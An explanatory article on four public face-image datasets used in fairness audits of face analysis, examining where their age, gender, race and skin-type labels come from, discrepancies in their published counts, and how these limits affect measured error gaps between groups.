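# Public Face-Image Datasets for Fairness Audits: Adience, UTKFace, Casual Conversations and MIAP, and the Limits of Their Demographic Labels

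## What is a fairness audit of face analysis, and what labels does it need?

Face analysis software infers something from a picture of a person, such as where the face is, how old the person looks, or whether the same face is already in a database. A fairness audit compares how often the software errs for different groups of people. University researchers, government laboratories and some vendors run these audits. They need pictures of many people, each with a demographic label that records which group the person belongs to, such as an age, gender, race or skin type. If the labels are wrong, or record something other than what the auditor assumes, the measured gap in error rates between groups may be wrong too.

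Auditors have taken many of their labels from four public datasets. Adience (2014) and UTKFace (2017) contain face images from the internet. Casual Conversations (2021) contains videos of paid participants. MIAP (More Inclusive Annotations for People, 2021) covers whole people in ordinary photographs, including some whose faces are barely visible.

### Four tasks and their errors

Face detection means finding where faces are in an image, without identifying whose they are. The software draws a rectangle around each face it finds. It errs when it misses a face or draws a rectangle where there is no face. Because a rectangle can also be slightly misplaced, testers divide the area that the drawn and correct rectangles share by the total area the two cover, and accept the detection only if the result is above a threshold, often 0.5. Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Disparities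 in Face Detection*, point out that detection precedes every other step, so bias in detection carries over into the later steps. A face that the detector misses never reaches the later software, and it can also be missing from the later error count if the tester scores only detected faces.

In gender classification, software assigns a face to a gender category, usually one of two. The result counts as an error if it differs from the category given in the dataset.

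Age estimates are commonly scored by whether they fall in the right age group or by how many years they are off. Eidinger, Enbar and Hassner introduced Adience in *Age and Gender Estimation of Unfiltered Faces*, which sorted faces into eight age groups and reported how often an estimate hit the exact group and how often it was at most one group away. One version of their system scored 45.1% on the first measure and 79.5% on the second, so a reader needs to know which measure an audit uses. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses mean absolute error, the average number of years between the estimated and true age, in either direction. In a 2014 test on a database of 6 million images, the most accurate algorithm had a mean absolute error of 4.3 years.

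Face recognition software either checks whether two photographs show the same person (one-to-one verification) or searches for a person in a database (one-to-many identification). NIST tests it in a separate programme from age estimation (Hanaoka 2025, *FATE*). NIST distinguishes false positives, which match photographs of two different people, from false negatives, which fail to match two photographs of one person. Someone whose own phone rejects them can try again, NIST observes, whereas a false positive in a database search puts the wrong person on a list of candidates for further scrutiny. Because the two errors do different harm, an audit of face recognition has to give both rates for each group.

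In face detection and recognition, an audit uses demographic labels only to sort people into groups. The auditor checks for errors against a separate record, which is the correct rectangle around the face in detection and the person's identity in recognition. In gender classification and age estimation, the demographic label is usually also the answer the software is scored against. If a dataset records a woman as a man and the software classifies her as a woman, the auditor counts a correct answer as an error and includes it in the errors for men.

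### Splitting the error rate by group

Disaggregated evaluation means reporting a system's error separately for each group instead of as one average. The invented figures below, for a gender classifier tested on 1,000 people, show why auditors do this.

| Group | People | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men | 450 | 4 | 0.9% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 350 | 7 | 2.0% |
| Darker-skinned men | 150 | 6 | 4.0% |
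| Darker-skinned women | 50 | 15 | 30.0% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 32 | 3.2% |

An overall error rate is the average of the group error rates, each weighted by the group's share of the test set. Darker-skinned women make up 5% of this test set, so their 30% error rate adds only 1.5 percentage points to the overall rate. Software that misclassified all 50 of them would still classify 93.3% of the people in the test correctly.

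Splitting the results by one label at a time reveals some differences but not the 30% error rate. The error rate is 5.5% for women and 1.7% for men, and 10.5% for darker-skinned people and 1.4% for lighter-skinned people. The 30% rate appears only for the intersectional group, meaning people who share two or more labels. With only 50 people in that group, each additional mistake raises its error rate by two percentage points.

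*A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (Schumann, Ricco and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind MIAP, notes that most definitions of fairness in machine learning presuppose a split of this kind. Official tests now routinely report results this way too. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page tabulates how both types of recognition error vary by age, sex and race, and Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* describes results from May 2026 with separate age-estimation errors for groups such as East African women and South East Asian men.

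### Where a label comes from

A demographic label can come from the person, an official record, an observer or a model.

A self-reported label records how the person pictured describes themselves. The age and gender labels in Casual Conversations are self-reported, and *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021) presents this as the dataset's distinguishing feature.

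A label from an official record is what an authority wrote down at the time, using its own categories. Hazirbas and colleagues give the example of MORPH, a collection of photographs of the same people over time, which takes its gender labels from government ID. Records often lack the attribute an auditor wants. In its audit of demographic effects in face recognition, NIST had race labels for mugshots but only country of birth for its other photographs, so it used country as a rough proxy for race in 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration. Labels derived from published records can also be wrong. ETH Zurich's *IMDB-WIKI*, a collection of celebrity photographs, calculates age from date of birth and the date of the picture, so the age can be wrong when the date is false or the picture is a still from a film that took years to make.

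A perceived label records how a person looked to someone else. For age, this is the person's apparent age, which can differ from the age on record. Adience and MIAP use perceived labels.

A machine-estimated label records a trained model's guess, which a person may or may not check afterwards. UTKFace's labels began this way.

All four can differ for one person even when every label is recorded correctly. A 52-year-old woman may report her age correctly, while an observer thinks she looks 45 and a model estimates 41. An auditor who compares error rates "for people over 50" will include or exclude her depending on which label the dataset contains.

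### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) made this kind of audit widely known. It tested whether commercial gender classifiers worked equally well across skin types. Buolamwini and Gebru preferred skin type to race because people within one racial category vary widely in appearance, and because racial categories change between countries and over time. They also noted that default camera settings favour lighter skin, so skin colour directly affects image quality.

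They used the Fitzpatrick skin type, a six-step dermatological scale of how skin reacts to sunlight. It runs from Type I, which always burns and never tans, to Type VI, which always tans and never burns. Researchers disagree about whether it reliably measures skin colour in photographs.

They first examined two existing test sets. IJB-A, which NIST released in 2015, contained 500 public figures at the time and was explicitly intended to be geographically diverse. Adience contained 2,284 people, of whom 2,194 had a picture clear enough to label. One of the two authors looked at a single picture of each person and assigned a skin type. They then grouped Types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, partly to reduce the effect of one-step errors, since they were judging from photographs without a measuring instrument or patient questionnaire. Confusing Type III with Type IV would still put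 a person in the wrong group. By this count, 79.6% of the people in IJB-A and 86.2% of those in Adience were lighter-skinned.

Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A (about 22 people) and 7.4% of Adience (about 162 people), though one caption in the paper mistakenly gives the 4.4% figure for Adience. Twenty-two people are too few to tell us much about a classifier's error rate. *FairFace* (2019), which introduced a face dataset with a more even racial balance, describes a similar skew towards white faces across the public datasets of the time.

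Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries provided a wide range of skin types and, because their parliaments ranked high for gender parity, a fairly even split between men and women. Parliamentarians were also practical to use because their identities were known and their photographs were freely licensed. Three annotators labelled gender and skin type, and a dermatologist gave the definitive skin types. Gender labels were based on names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance. Of the people in the set, 46.4% were darker-skinned, and 21.3%, about 270 people, were darker-skinned women.

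In April and May 2017 the authors ran the portraits through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service run by a Chinese company. The percentages below are the shares of each group that the software misclassified.

| Classifier (2017) | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
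| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

These numbers are old and don't measure products on sale today, but their pattern is still of interest. All three classifiers did worst on darker-skinned women, yet Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, so darker skin by itself cannot explain its errors. The overall error rates also depended on the mix of people in the test set. If Microsoft's error rates for the four groups had stayed the same on Adience's mix of people, its overall error would have been about 2.7% instead of 6.3%, even though the classifier would have been no more accurate for any group.

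One objection is that the African portraits were of lower quality than the European ones, so the audit might have measured differences in image quality. Buolamwini and Gebru responded by analysing South Africa alone, whose parliamentary portraits were consistent and covered the widest range of skin types. There, Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and nobody else. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, so a classifier with a true error rate of 10% for that group could have made no mistakes by chance. But 10% is still well below 23.8%, and the comparison with lighter-skinned men is more reliable because there were about 64 of them. The analysis did not establish the cause, though Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that skin type might be a proxy for face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the companies' training data.

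### The four datasets

Adience and UTKFace both predate *Gender Shades*, and their makers had other purposes. Eidinger and colleagues made Adience for building and testing age and gender estimators. The source paper for UTKFace is *Age Progression/Regression by Conditional Adversarial Autoencoder*, for which Zhang, Song and Qi (2017) gathered faces to train a model that redraws a person as older or younger. They also proposed age estimation as a use, and their research group, AICIP, lists it among the released dataset's uses.

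The two later datasets, Casual Conversations and MIAP, were fairness projects from the start, and their terms of use reflect this. Facebook AI's *Casual Conversations dataset* page allows users to evaluate models against the labels but not to train on them. *Open Images Extended* (Schumann, Ricco and colleagues, 2021), the data card for MIAP, permits training a person detector but warns against building gender or age classifiers.

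| Dataset | Maker | Source of pictures | Size | Source of each label | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adience (2014) | The company Adience and the Open University of Israel | Public Flickr albums, uploaded automatically from iPhones | 26,580 photographs of 2,284 people | Age, gender: observers | Creative Commons |
| UTKFace (2017) | University of Tennessee | The internet | Over 20,000 faces | Age, gender, race: a model, then a human check | Non-commercial research only |
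| Casual Conversations (2021) | Facebook | Videos of paid adults in five US cities | 45,186 videos of 3,011 people | Age, gender: the person; skin type: observers | Limited; no training on the labels |
| MIAP (2021) | Google | Open Images, a collection of Flickr photographs | 100,000 photographs with 454,331 boxes around people | Age range, gender presentation: observers | Creative Commons (CC BY 4.0) for the annotations |

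None of the four datasets has labels taken from official records. An auditor using the supplied labels can compare error rates by skin type only with Casual Conversations, and by race only with UTKFace.

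## What do Adience and UTKFace contain, and who labelled them?

Adience and UTKFace both contain images of single faces cropped from internet pictures. People labelled Adience by hand, while a model estimated the initial labels for UTKFace. Neither dataset, as released, fully matches its published description.

### How Adience's makers chose and labelled the faces

Eidinger and colleagues wanted photographs that nobody had selected for quality. Owners of an iPhone 5 or later could have every picture copied automatically to an album on the photo-sharing site Flickr, and could then make the album public. The team built Adience from about 200 such albums. Many of the photographs are blurred or badly lit. The team's gender classifier correctly classified 87.5% of faces when trained and tested on an older collection of posed group photographs, but only 76.1% when trained and tested on Adience.

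The team first ran a standard face detector, Viola-Jones, on every photograph. People often tilt their heads in selfies, so the team rotated each photograph through a full circle in 5-degree steps and ran the detector at each angle. This recovered tilted faces, but not those the detector missed at every angle.

A second program then located 68 points on each face, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. If it failed, the team discarded the face as too noisy or too small. This step could exclude people in the background or in blurred pictures, and people whose hair, hands or glasses hid part of the face. The team also used the program to estimate which way each head was facing, and discarded faces turned more than 45 degrees from the camera, so Adience has no profiles.

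Eidinger and colleagues do not report how many faces each filtering step removed, or whose faces they were. This matters most for audits of face detection, because a detector had already found every face in Adience. If Viola-Jones missed darker-skinned people more often, many of the faces needed to measure that gap are missing from the dataset. Buolamwini and Gebru also measured Adience's large lighter-skinned majority after this filtering, so we cannot tell from their result whether the albums or the filters caused the imbalance.

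Finally, people labelled the remaining faces for age, gender and identity, using the face itself as well as tags, captions and other photographs in the same album. *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?* (2022), a later audit, calls the resulting ages "apparent", which is only partly accurate. A caption about a fortieth birthday would give the labeller something close to the person's true age, but the labeller could judge a stranger in the background only by appearance. Eidinger and colleagues do not say which labels relied on such context, how many people did the labelling, or how often they agreed.

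Adience's makers corrected "a number of wrong gender labels" in December 2014 after a user reported them, according to the dataset's download page, *Unfiltered faces for gender and age classification*. They kept the old files available for comparison with earlier results, so two audits of Adience may use different gender labels.

### How many Adience faces have usable labels?

Adience is advertised as having 26,580 photographs, or about 12 per person, but far fewer are labelled with both an age group and a gender. The table below is based on Eidinger and colleagues' published breakdown, with the sums recalculated.

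| Age group | Male | Female | Age label only | All with an age label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 745 | 682 | 1,092 | 2,519 |
| 4–6 | 928 | 1,234 | 1 | 2,163 |
| 8–13 | 934 | 1,360 | 7 | 2,301 |
| 15–20 | 734 | 919 | 2 | 1,655 |
| 25–32 | 2,308 | 2,589 | 53 | 4,950 |
| 38–43 | 1,294 | 1,056 | 0 | 2,350 |
| 48–53 | 392 | 433 | 5 | 830 |
| 60 and over | 442 | 427 | 6 | 875 |
| Recalculated sum | 7,777 | 8,700 | 1,166 | 17,643 |
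| Total printed in the paper | 8,192 | 9,411 | – | – |

The faces with both age and gender labels add up to 16,477, or 62% of the advertised 26,580, but the paper gives a total of 19,487. Its totals of 8,192 males and 9,411 females are also higher than the sums of their columns, by 415 and 711. Those two totals may include faces with a gender label but no age group, but together they come to 17,603, still 1,884 short of the printed total. In the paper's separate breakdown for faces within 5 degrees of frontal, the cells add up to 11,526, but the printed total is 13,649.

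The advertised total includes a further 8,937 photographs that are not in any age group. Eidinger and colleagues mention that some faces could not be reliably labelled for age, but they give no number. An auditor should count the labels in the downloaded files before quoting a sample size.

The labelled faces in Adience are mostly young. Of the photographs with both age and gender labels, 36% show children up to 13, 30% show adults aged 25 to 32, and 10% show people aged 48 and over. The smallest group by age and gender is men aged 48 to 53, with 392 photographs. At the dataset's average of about 12 photographs per person, that would be about 34 men.

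Nearly all the faces labelled with an age but no gender are those of babies and toddlers. Although the labellers could consult the rest of the album, they left 43% of the 0–2 group without a gender label.

### The gaps between Adience's age groups

Adience's eight age groups leave out twenty-two ages below 60, including 21 to 24. Eidinger and colleagues do not explain whether labellers put a 22-year-old in the nearest group or left the age blank.

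Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021) described the groups as continuous in *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, an audit of three companies' face detectors. *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?* repeats that description.

| Adience's own groups | Ages missing before the next group | Groups as the audits describe them |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 3 | 0–2 |
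| 4–6 | 7 | 3–7 |
| 8–13 | 14 | 8–14 |
| 15–20 | 21–24 | 15–24 |
| 25–32 | 33–37 | 25–35 |
| 38–43 | 44–47 | 36–45 |
| 48–53 | 54–59 | 46–59 |
| 60 and over | none | 60 and over |

Because of this difference, a reader of the audits would take an error rate for the seventh group to cover everyone from 46 to 59, a span of 14 years, when the dataset's own definition covers six. If the labellers left out people in the gaps, Adience also makes age-group classification look easier than it is, because the software is never tested on a 22-year-old who could pass for 20 or 25.

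### What UTKFace records about each face

AICIP, the group that released UTKFace, put the labels in the file names rather than in a separate table. Each name gives age, gender, race, and date and time, in that order. Age is a whole number from 0 to 116. Gender is 0 for male or 1 for female. Race is 0 for White, 1 for Black, 2 for Asian, 3 for Indian or 4 for "Others", for which AICIP gives Hispanic, Latino and Middle Eastern people as examples. A file name beginning 34_1_3 therefore labels the person as a 34-year-old Indian woman. The date is when AICIP collected the picture, not when it was taken, so it doesn't help check the age.

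This format cannot record a source address or doubt about a label. Every newborn must be labelled male or female, even though Adience's labellers left many babies' gender blank. UTKFace also has no identity labels, as *Dual-reference Age Synthesis* (2019) notes, so an auditor cannot easily tell whether two pictures show the same person. Auditors also cannot report separate results for Hispanic and Middle Eastern people, since both have the same code.

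AICIP says only that the images came from the internet. Researchers usually cite Zhang and colleagues as the source, but their paper describes a smaller collection of 10,670 images. About 3,000 came from existing datasets, MORPH and the celebrity collection CACD. The other 7,670 came from Bing and Google searches for terms such as "baby" and "15 years old". The team took age and gender from captions or from an age estimator by Gil Levi and Adience co-creator Tal Hassner, and sorted ages into ten bands ending at 80. The paper does not mention race labels. UTKFace is more than twice as large, includes ages up to 116 and has a race label for each face. It may include some of the 7,670 search results, but AICIP does not say so.

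### How DEX estimates age

AICIP says that an algorithm, DEX, produced the age, gender and race labels and that "a human annotator" then checked them. DEX (Deep EXpectation) is an age estimator from ETH Zurich, described in *Deep expectation of real and apparent age from a single image* (Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool, 2016).

DEX finds the face, turns it upright and crops the picture, leaving a margin around the face. The crop goes into a neural network trained first to recognise 1,000 kinds of object, then trained further on photographs from IMDB-WIKI, the celebrity collection whose calculated ages are sometimes wrong. The collection has 523,051 pictures, 88% from the film site IMDb and the rest from Wikipedia.

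The network does not produce a single age directly. It gives a probability for each of 101 ages, from 0 to 100, and DEX takes their average, weighted by probability:

estimated age = (0 × p₀) + (1 × p₁) + … + (100 × p₁₀₀)

Here p₀ is the probability that the person is 0 years old, p₁ that they are 1, and so on. If the network gives a probability of 0.2 to age 30, 0.5 to age 40 and 0.3 to age 50, the estimate is 6 + 20 + 15 = 41. In one of Rothe and colleagues' tests, using this average instead of the most probable age reduced the mean error from 3.52 to 3.25 years.

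The average can't exceed 100, and it reaches 100 only if the network gives no probability to any younger age. UTKFace's labels from 101 to 116 must therefore have another source. Estimates for the youngest faces also shift towards the middle of the scale. For example, a newborn given a probability of 0.8 for age 0 and 0.2 for age 5 gets an estimated age of 1.

### Which UTKFace labels could DEX have produced?

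DEX could have produced the age labels up to 100, and a separate gender network that ETH Zurich also released could have produced the gender labels. The gender network uses 0 for female and 1 for male, the reverse of UTKFace's coding, so AICIP would have had to swap the numbers.

UTKFace's race labels cannot have come from the models ETH Zurich released, because none of them predicts race. IMDB-WIKI also has no race labels that could be used to train such a model. The annotator may have assigned race by eye, or AICIP may have used some other model, but AICIP's description of the dataset gives no evidence for either explanation. Every audit that uses these race labels therefore relies on labels whose origin is undocumented.

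The accuracy of the age labels is also uncertain. ETH Zurich released one network that estimates real age and another adjusted to match observers' guesses, and AICIP does not specify which it used. DEX's published accuracy is also a poor guide to its accuracy on UTKFace. Rothe and colleagues report a mean absolute error of 2.68 years on MORPH and 3.09 on FG-NET, a small collection of ageing photographs, but they had first trained the network on other pictures from each dataset. AICIP could not have done this for UTKFace without knowing people's true ages. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Age Estimation*, Paplhám and Franc (2023) compared age estimators across seven datasets and found that all of them did significantly worse on datasets they had not been trained on. DEX's average error on UTKFace was therefore probably more than three years, at least before the human check.

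It is unclear how much the check improved the labels. AICIP mentions one annotator, although Dooley and colleagues refer to "human annotators". AICIP does not report what information the annotator had or how many labels changed. Someone looking at a face can easily tell that a toddler is not 40, but has little basis for changing 41 to 46, so the check probably removed gross errors and left most of the smaller ones. If DEX tends to overestimate age for one group, that tendency probably remains in UTKFace's labels.

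This also complicates the use of UTKFace to test age estimators. DEX would seem almost perfect on the dataset, because its own estimates are the labels wherever the annotator left them unchanged. *Pairwise Learning Increases Data Efficiency in Deep Neural Networks* (Bain, Rashidi and Chrastil, 2026) reports a mean absolute error of 3.64 years on UTKFace, against a previous best of about 3.70. That improvement of about three weeks is very small compared with the likely errors in the labels. Some researchers nevertheless treat the labels as true ages. *Dual-reference Age Synthesis*, for example, calls them "real ages".

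### How many UTKFace images are in each group?

AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition*, count 24,085 UTKFace images by race. They appear to have used the uncropped version, since they mention upper-body and full-body pictures. *Reducing Racial Bias in Facial Age Prediction using Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) gives counts for the aligned and cropped version.

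| Race label | Uncropped | Share | Cropped | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10,207 | 42.4% | 10,078 | 1.3% |
| Black | 4,555 | 18.9% | 4,526 | 0.6% |
| Asian | 3,585 | 14.9% | 3,434 | 4.2% |
| Indian | 4,027 | 16.7% | 3,975 | 1.3% |
| Others | 1,711 | 7.1% | 1,692 | 1.1% |
| All | 24,085 | 100% | 23,705 | 1.6% |

The number of Asian faces falls much more than the other counts between the two versions. AICIP made the crops with Dlib, a library that detects faces and locates points on them. Perhaps Dlib failed more often on the pictures labelled Asian, which would make the cropped version another dataset that leaves out more difficult faces from some groups than from others. The two papers may also have used different releases, and neither includes an explanation of the difference.

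AlDahoul and colleagues count 12,566 male and 11,520 female images, one more in total than they count by race. Their age counts follow.

| Age | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 3,330 | 13.8% |
| 10–19 | 1,551 | 6.4% |
| 20–39 | 11,911 | 49.5% |
| 40–59 | 4,555 | 18.9% |
| 60 and over | 2,738 | 11.4% |

UTKFace has about three times as many pictures of people aged 60 and over as Adience does. Teenagers are the smallest age group in UTKFace.

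Other papers give slightly different totals, including 23,709 in *Facial Aging and Rejuvenation by Conditional Multi-Adversarial Autoencoder with Ordinal Regression* (2018) and 23,689 in *Teacher-Student Training and Triplet Loss* (2021), but a difference of 20 images hardly matters for an error rate. The discrepancy is larger in *Towards Reducing Bias in Gender Classification* (2019), where Teru and Chakraborty give a total of 23,070. They also put about 88% of their training images in the first race category, although White faces make up less than half of the dataset by the counts above.

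Such discrepancies may become harder to resolve. *UTKFace Aligned & Cropped Faces Dataset*, a copy on Hugging Face, reports that the original link to the cropped version no longer works. Auditors who use a copy should record which one and how many images it contained.

### Has anyone measured UTKFace's label errors?

Several researchers have found or corrected errors in UTKFace, but their papers do not give an error rate for the dataset. Teru and Chakraborty corrected "a few wrongly labelled images" by hand, without stating how many or which labels were wrong. Bain and colleagues write that "tens of" images have a wrong label or are impossible to judge, such as a picture showing little more than an eye. Even 99 such images would be about 0.4% of the dataset, but this figure covers only conspicuous problems, not subtler errors such as a 47-year-old labelled 41.

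Bain and colleagues also tried removing doubtful images automatically. Their method estimates a person's age by comparing the face with many labelled reference faces. They applied it to the reference faces themselves and discarded the 7.5% whose estimated ages were furthest from their labels. The procedure would discard the same share of a perfectly labelled dataset, so 7.5% is not an error rate. It also relies on a model trained on UTKFace's own labels, so it would tend to miss consistent errors in them, such as overstating the age of one group throughout.

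Taner Danışman has published manually corrected gender labels for ten datasets, including Adience and UTKFace, on GitLab. An auditor could compare them with the original labels to see how often they differ in each group, and could rerun an audit with each set. The corrections are still one observer's judgement of a photograph, so they can reveal careless mistakes but not how the people pictured would describe themselves.

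In their 2022 audit, Dooley and colleagues sorted UTKFace's exact ages into four bands: 0–18, 19–45, 45–65 and over 65. They considered the original ages "likely misspecified", since nobody can reliably tell a person's exact age from a photograph. A five-year error does not change the band of someone labelled 30, but it can move someone labelled 63 into the oldest band.

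## What does MIAP contain, and why was it made?

MIAP is a second set of labels for 100,000 photographs that Google had already labelled for its Open Images dataset. In about 30% of those photographs, the first set had left out at least one person.

### How Open Images left people out

Open Images contains about 9 million photographs published on Flickr under a Creative Commons licence. Annotators drew boxes around objects in 1.9 million of them. The boxes belong to 600 classes arranged in a hierarchy, in which "person" has the subclasses man, woman, boy and girl.

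Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues explain in *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) that nobody could check every image for every possible label, so image classifiers proposed likely labels and people confirmed or rejected them. Annotators then drew boxes only for confirmed labels. To avoid boxing the same object twice, for example as both an animal and a zebra, the team dropped any label that had a confirmed subclass in the same image. An image labelled "animal", "zebra" and "car" would get boxes for the zebra and the car, but not for a bird standing next to them.

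Schumann and colleagues show how this affected people with a photograph of a woman and several men in suits. The classifier proposed the labels "person", "woman" and "suit", but not "man", and annotators confirmed all three. Because "woman" is a subclass of "person", the team dropped "person". Annotators then boxed only women and suits, so the men got no boxes of their own. If the classifier had proposed only "person" and "suit", the annotators would have boxed everyone.

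The same thing happened to a woman in a photograph labelled "person" and "man" but not "woman". Even if the classifier proposed all five labels, annotators could skip someone who did not clearly look like a man, woman, boy or girl.

The word "girl" was also a problem, because English speakers use it for adult women as well as children, whereas "boy" usually means a child. Schumann and Ricco point out in *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations in the Open Images Extended* (2021) that whether annotators asked to box girls included a young woman could depend on how old she looked to them and what the word meant in their culture. In one photograph, two people have boxes labeled "girl" and several others of similar age have none.

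These gaps can distort an audit of a person detector (software that finds whole people). The auditor may count a false detection if the detector finds one of the unboxed men, and records no error if it misses him. Open Images lists the confirmed labels for each image, so an auditor can work out which images may be missing boxes, but excluding those images also removes the people in them from the test. A detector trained on the incomplete boxes might learn to ignore the same kinds of people, but Schumann and colleagues did not test this.

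### How annotators relabelled the images

Google took a random sample of images that had at least one of the five person labels, with 70,000 from the training set and 30,000 from the validation and test sets, which researchers reserve for checking models. According to the data card by Schumann and colleagues, paid workers in India completed the new labels between late 2019 and early 2020.

Annotators boxed every person before recording anyone's gender or age, so a disagreement about who counts as a girl could no longer leave someone without a box. They drew a single box around groups of five or more, and they also boxed paintings and figurines of people. The dataset marks both cases, so an auditor who wants only individual, real people can remove them.

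For each box, annotators labelled the person's perceived gender presentation as predominantly feminine, predominantly masculine or unknown. They were instructed to consider the person's whole appearance and avoid rigid stereotypes. For example, a person wearing jewellery could still present as predominantly masculine, and a person with short hair as predominantly feminine. Annotators could choose the feminine or masculine label even if the face was hidden, but were to choose "unknown" if the image gave them too little information.

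There is no non-binary label because, Schumann and colleagues argue, a photograph cannot show a person's gender identity, which only that person can report.

The age labels are young, middle, older and unknown. Annotators worked from example pictures, and the data card gives no age limits in years. An annotator who could form an impression of someone's age but was unsure between two groups had to choose the older one. A teenager who might pass for an adult would therefore be labelled "middle", and "older" probably includes some people others would call middle-aged. Schumann and colleagues do not report how many annotators judged each person or how often they agreed.

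### How many boxes did the relabelling add?

The relabelling added boxes to 30,474 images and raised the total number of boxes from 357,870 to 454,331, an increase of 27%. In the table below, the Open Images counts come from the original class names, so a box for "woman" counts as feminine for gender and middle for age, and a box for "person" counts as unknown for both. Open Images had no class for older people.

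| Label | Open Images boxes | MIAP boxes | Share of MIAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predominantly feminine | 76,283 | 100,672 | 22.2% |
| Predominantly masculine | 143,320 | 174,047 | 38.3% |
| Unknown gender presentation | 138,267 | 179,612 | 39.5% |
| Young | 21,548 | 28,806 | 6.3% |
| Middle | 198,055 | 233,674 | 51.4% |
| Older | – | 9,023 | 2.0% |
| Unknown age | 138,267 | 182,828 | 40.2% |
| All boxes | 357,870 | 454,331 | 100% |

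The number of boxes labeled feminine rose by 32%, and the number labeled masculine rose by 21%. Some of these people may already have had a generic "person" box and gained only a gender label, so the increases do not show how many women and men the original annotators had missed. MIAP has 1.7 masculine boxes for each feminine one, down from 1.9.

About 33% of the training images gained boxes, compared with 24% of the validation and test images, which Kuznetsova and colleagues had annotated using a stricter and more expensive procedure. Annotators drew boxes for every confirmed label, and the team removed a "person" box only if it almost coincided with a subclass box. A man could still go unboxed if the classifier had proposed "woman" but neither "man" nor "person".

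MIAP covers about 5% of the Open Images photographs that have boxes. Since Google chose the sample at random, about a third of the other training images with a person label are probably missing boxes too.

Google's own reviewers were worried that nearly 40% of ages were unknown and could not tell whether this was acceptable, according to *Data Cards*, a paper on documenting datasets (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022). The MIAP team attributed the unknown ages to small boxes, since about 30% of boxes cover less than 1% of the image. In an image of 1,600 by 1,200 pixels, such a box might be 100 pixels wide and 190 high, with a head about 25 pixels tall.

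Small size explains only some of the unknown labels. Of the boxes with both gender and age unknown, 48.5% cover less than 1% of the image, compared with 17.2% of those with both labels known. More than half of the boxes with neither label are larger, so something else, such as an object blocking the view, must have made many of those people hard to judge. An auditor who leaves out the unknowns will probably remove many of the people who are hardest to detect.

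### Were women missing more often than men?

Schumann and colleagues tested whether the missing boxes followed a pattern using normalised pointwise mutual information (nPMI). This measures how much more or less often two things occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(x, y) = ln [p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))]

nPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) / (−ln p(x, y))

Here x means that an image had missing boxes, and y means that it contains someone with a particular label. The shares of images with each are p(x) and p(y), and the share with both is p(x, y). The nPMI is 0 if the two are unrelated, 1 if they always occur together and −1 if they never do. The authors also calculated the nPMI for images without missing boxes and subtracted it from the first value.

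| Attribute | Label | Difference in nPMI |
|---|---|---|
| Gender presentation | Feminine | 0.365 |
| Gender presentation | Masculine | 0.251 |
| Gender presentation | Unknown | 0.458 |
| Age | Young | 0.236 |
| Age | Middle | 0.156 |
| Age | Older | 0.155 |
| Age | Unknown | 0.453 |

The value of 0.365 does not mean that women were 36.5% more likely to be missing. To illustrate the scale, suppose that 300 of 1,000 images had missing boxes, and that people labelled feminine appeared in 180 of those 300 images (60%) and in 210 of the other 700 (30%). They would then appear in 39% of all images.

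nPMI(missing, feminine) = ln [0.18 / (0.30 × 0.39)] / (−ln 0.18) = 0.25

nPMI(not missing, feminine) = ln [0.21 / (0.70 × 0.39)] / (−ln 0.21) = −0.17

The difference is 0.42. In this invented case, a label twice as common in images with missing boxes gets a value slightly higher than the real one for the label "feminine".

All seven differences are positive, probably because crowded images have more people who could be missed and are also more likely to contain any given label. It is more useful to compare the labels with each other, which shows that missing boxes were more strongly associated with feminine than with masculine labels. Schumann and colleagues suggest that confusion between "woman" and "girl" may be the reason.

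This evidence is weaker than it looks because the calculation, as described, counts images, not individual people. The photograph of the woman and the men in suits would strengthen the association between missing boxes and feminine labels, even though the people without boxes were men. A direct answer would need the share of women and the share of men who had no box in Open Images, which the paper does not report.

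The low value for older people is also hard to interpret, because rare labels get low values. If a label appears in 6% of the images with missing boxes and 3% of the others, it is again twice as common in the first group, but the difference in nPMI is only 0.18. Only 9,023 boxes in the 100,000 images are labelled older, so people with that label can appear in at most 9% of the images. Older people may therefore have been missing about as disproportionately as women, although Schumann and colleagues describe the age labels as the least skewed.

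### What is missing from MIAP?

MIAP has no skin-tone labels and no face boxes. Each box surrounds a person's visible body, even if the person is facing away from the camera. If a face detector finds nothing inside a box, the auditor cannot tell from the annotations whether the detector missed a face or no face was visible. *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?* notes that few datasets have both correct face rectangles and demographic labels.

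The downloadable data differs from the paper's counts only in its gender labels. Before release, Schumann and colleagues changed the gender presentation of everyone labelled young to "unknown", so an auditor cannot compare girls with boys. The paper's counts include the original labels. The data card mentions the change but repeats the paper's figure of 39.5% for unknown gender. The true share in the released data is between 39.5% and 45.9%, which would be the share if every young person originally had a gender label.

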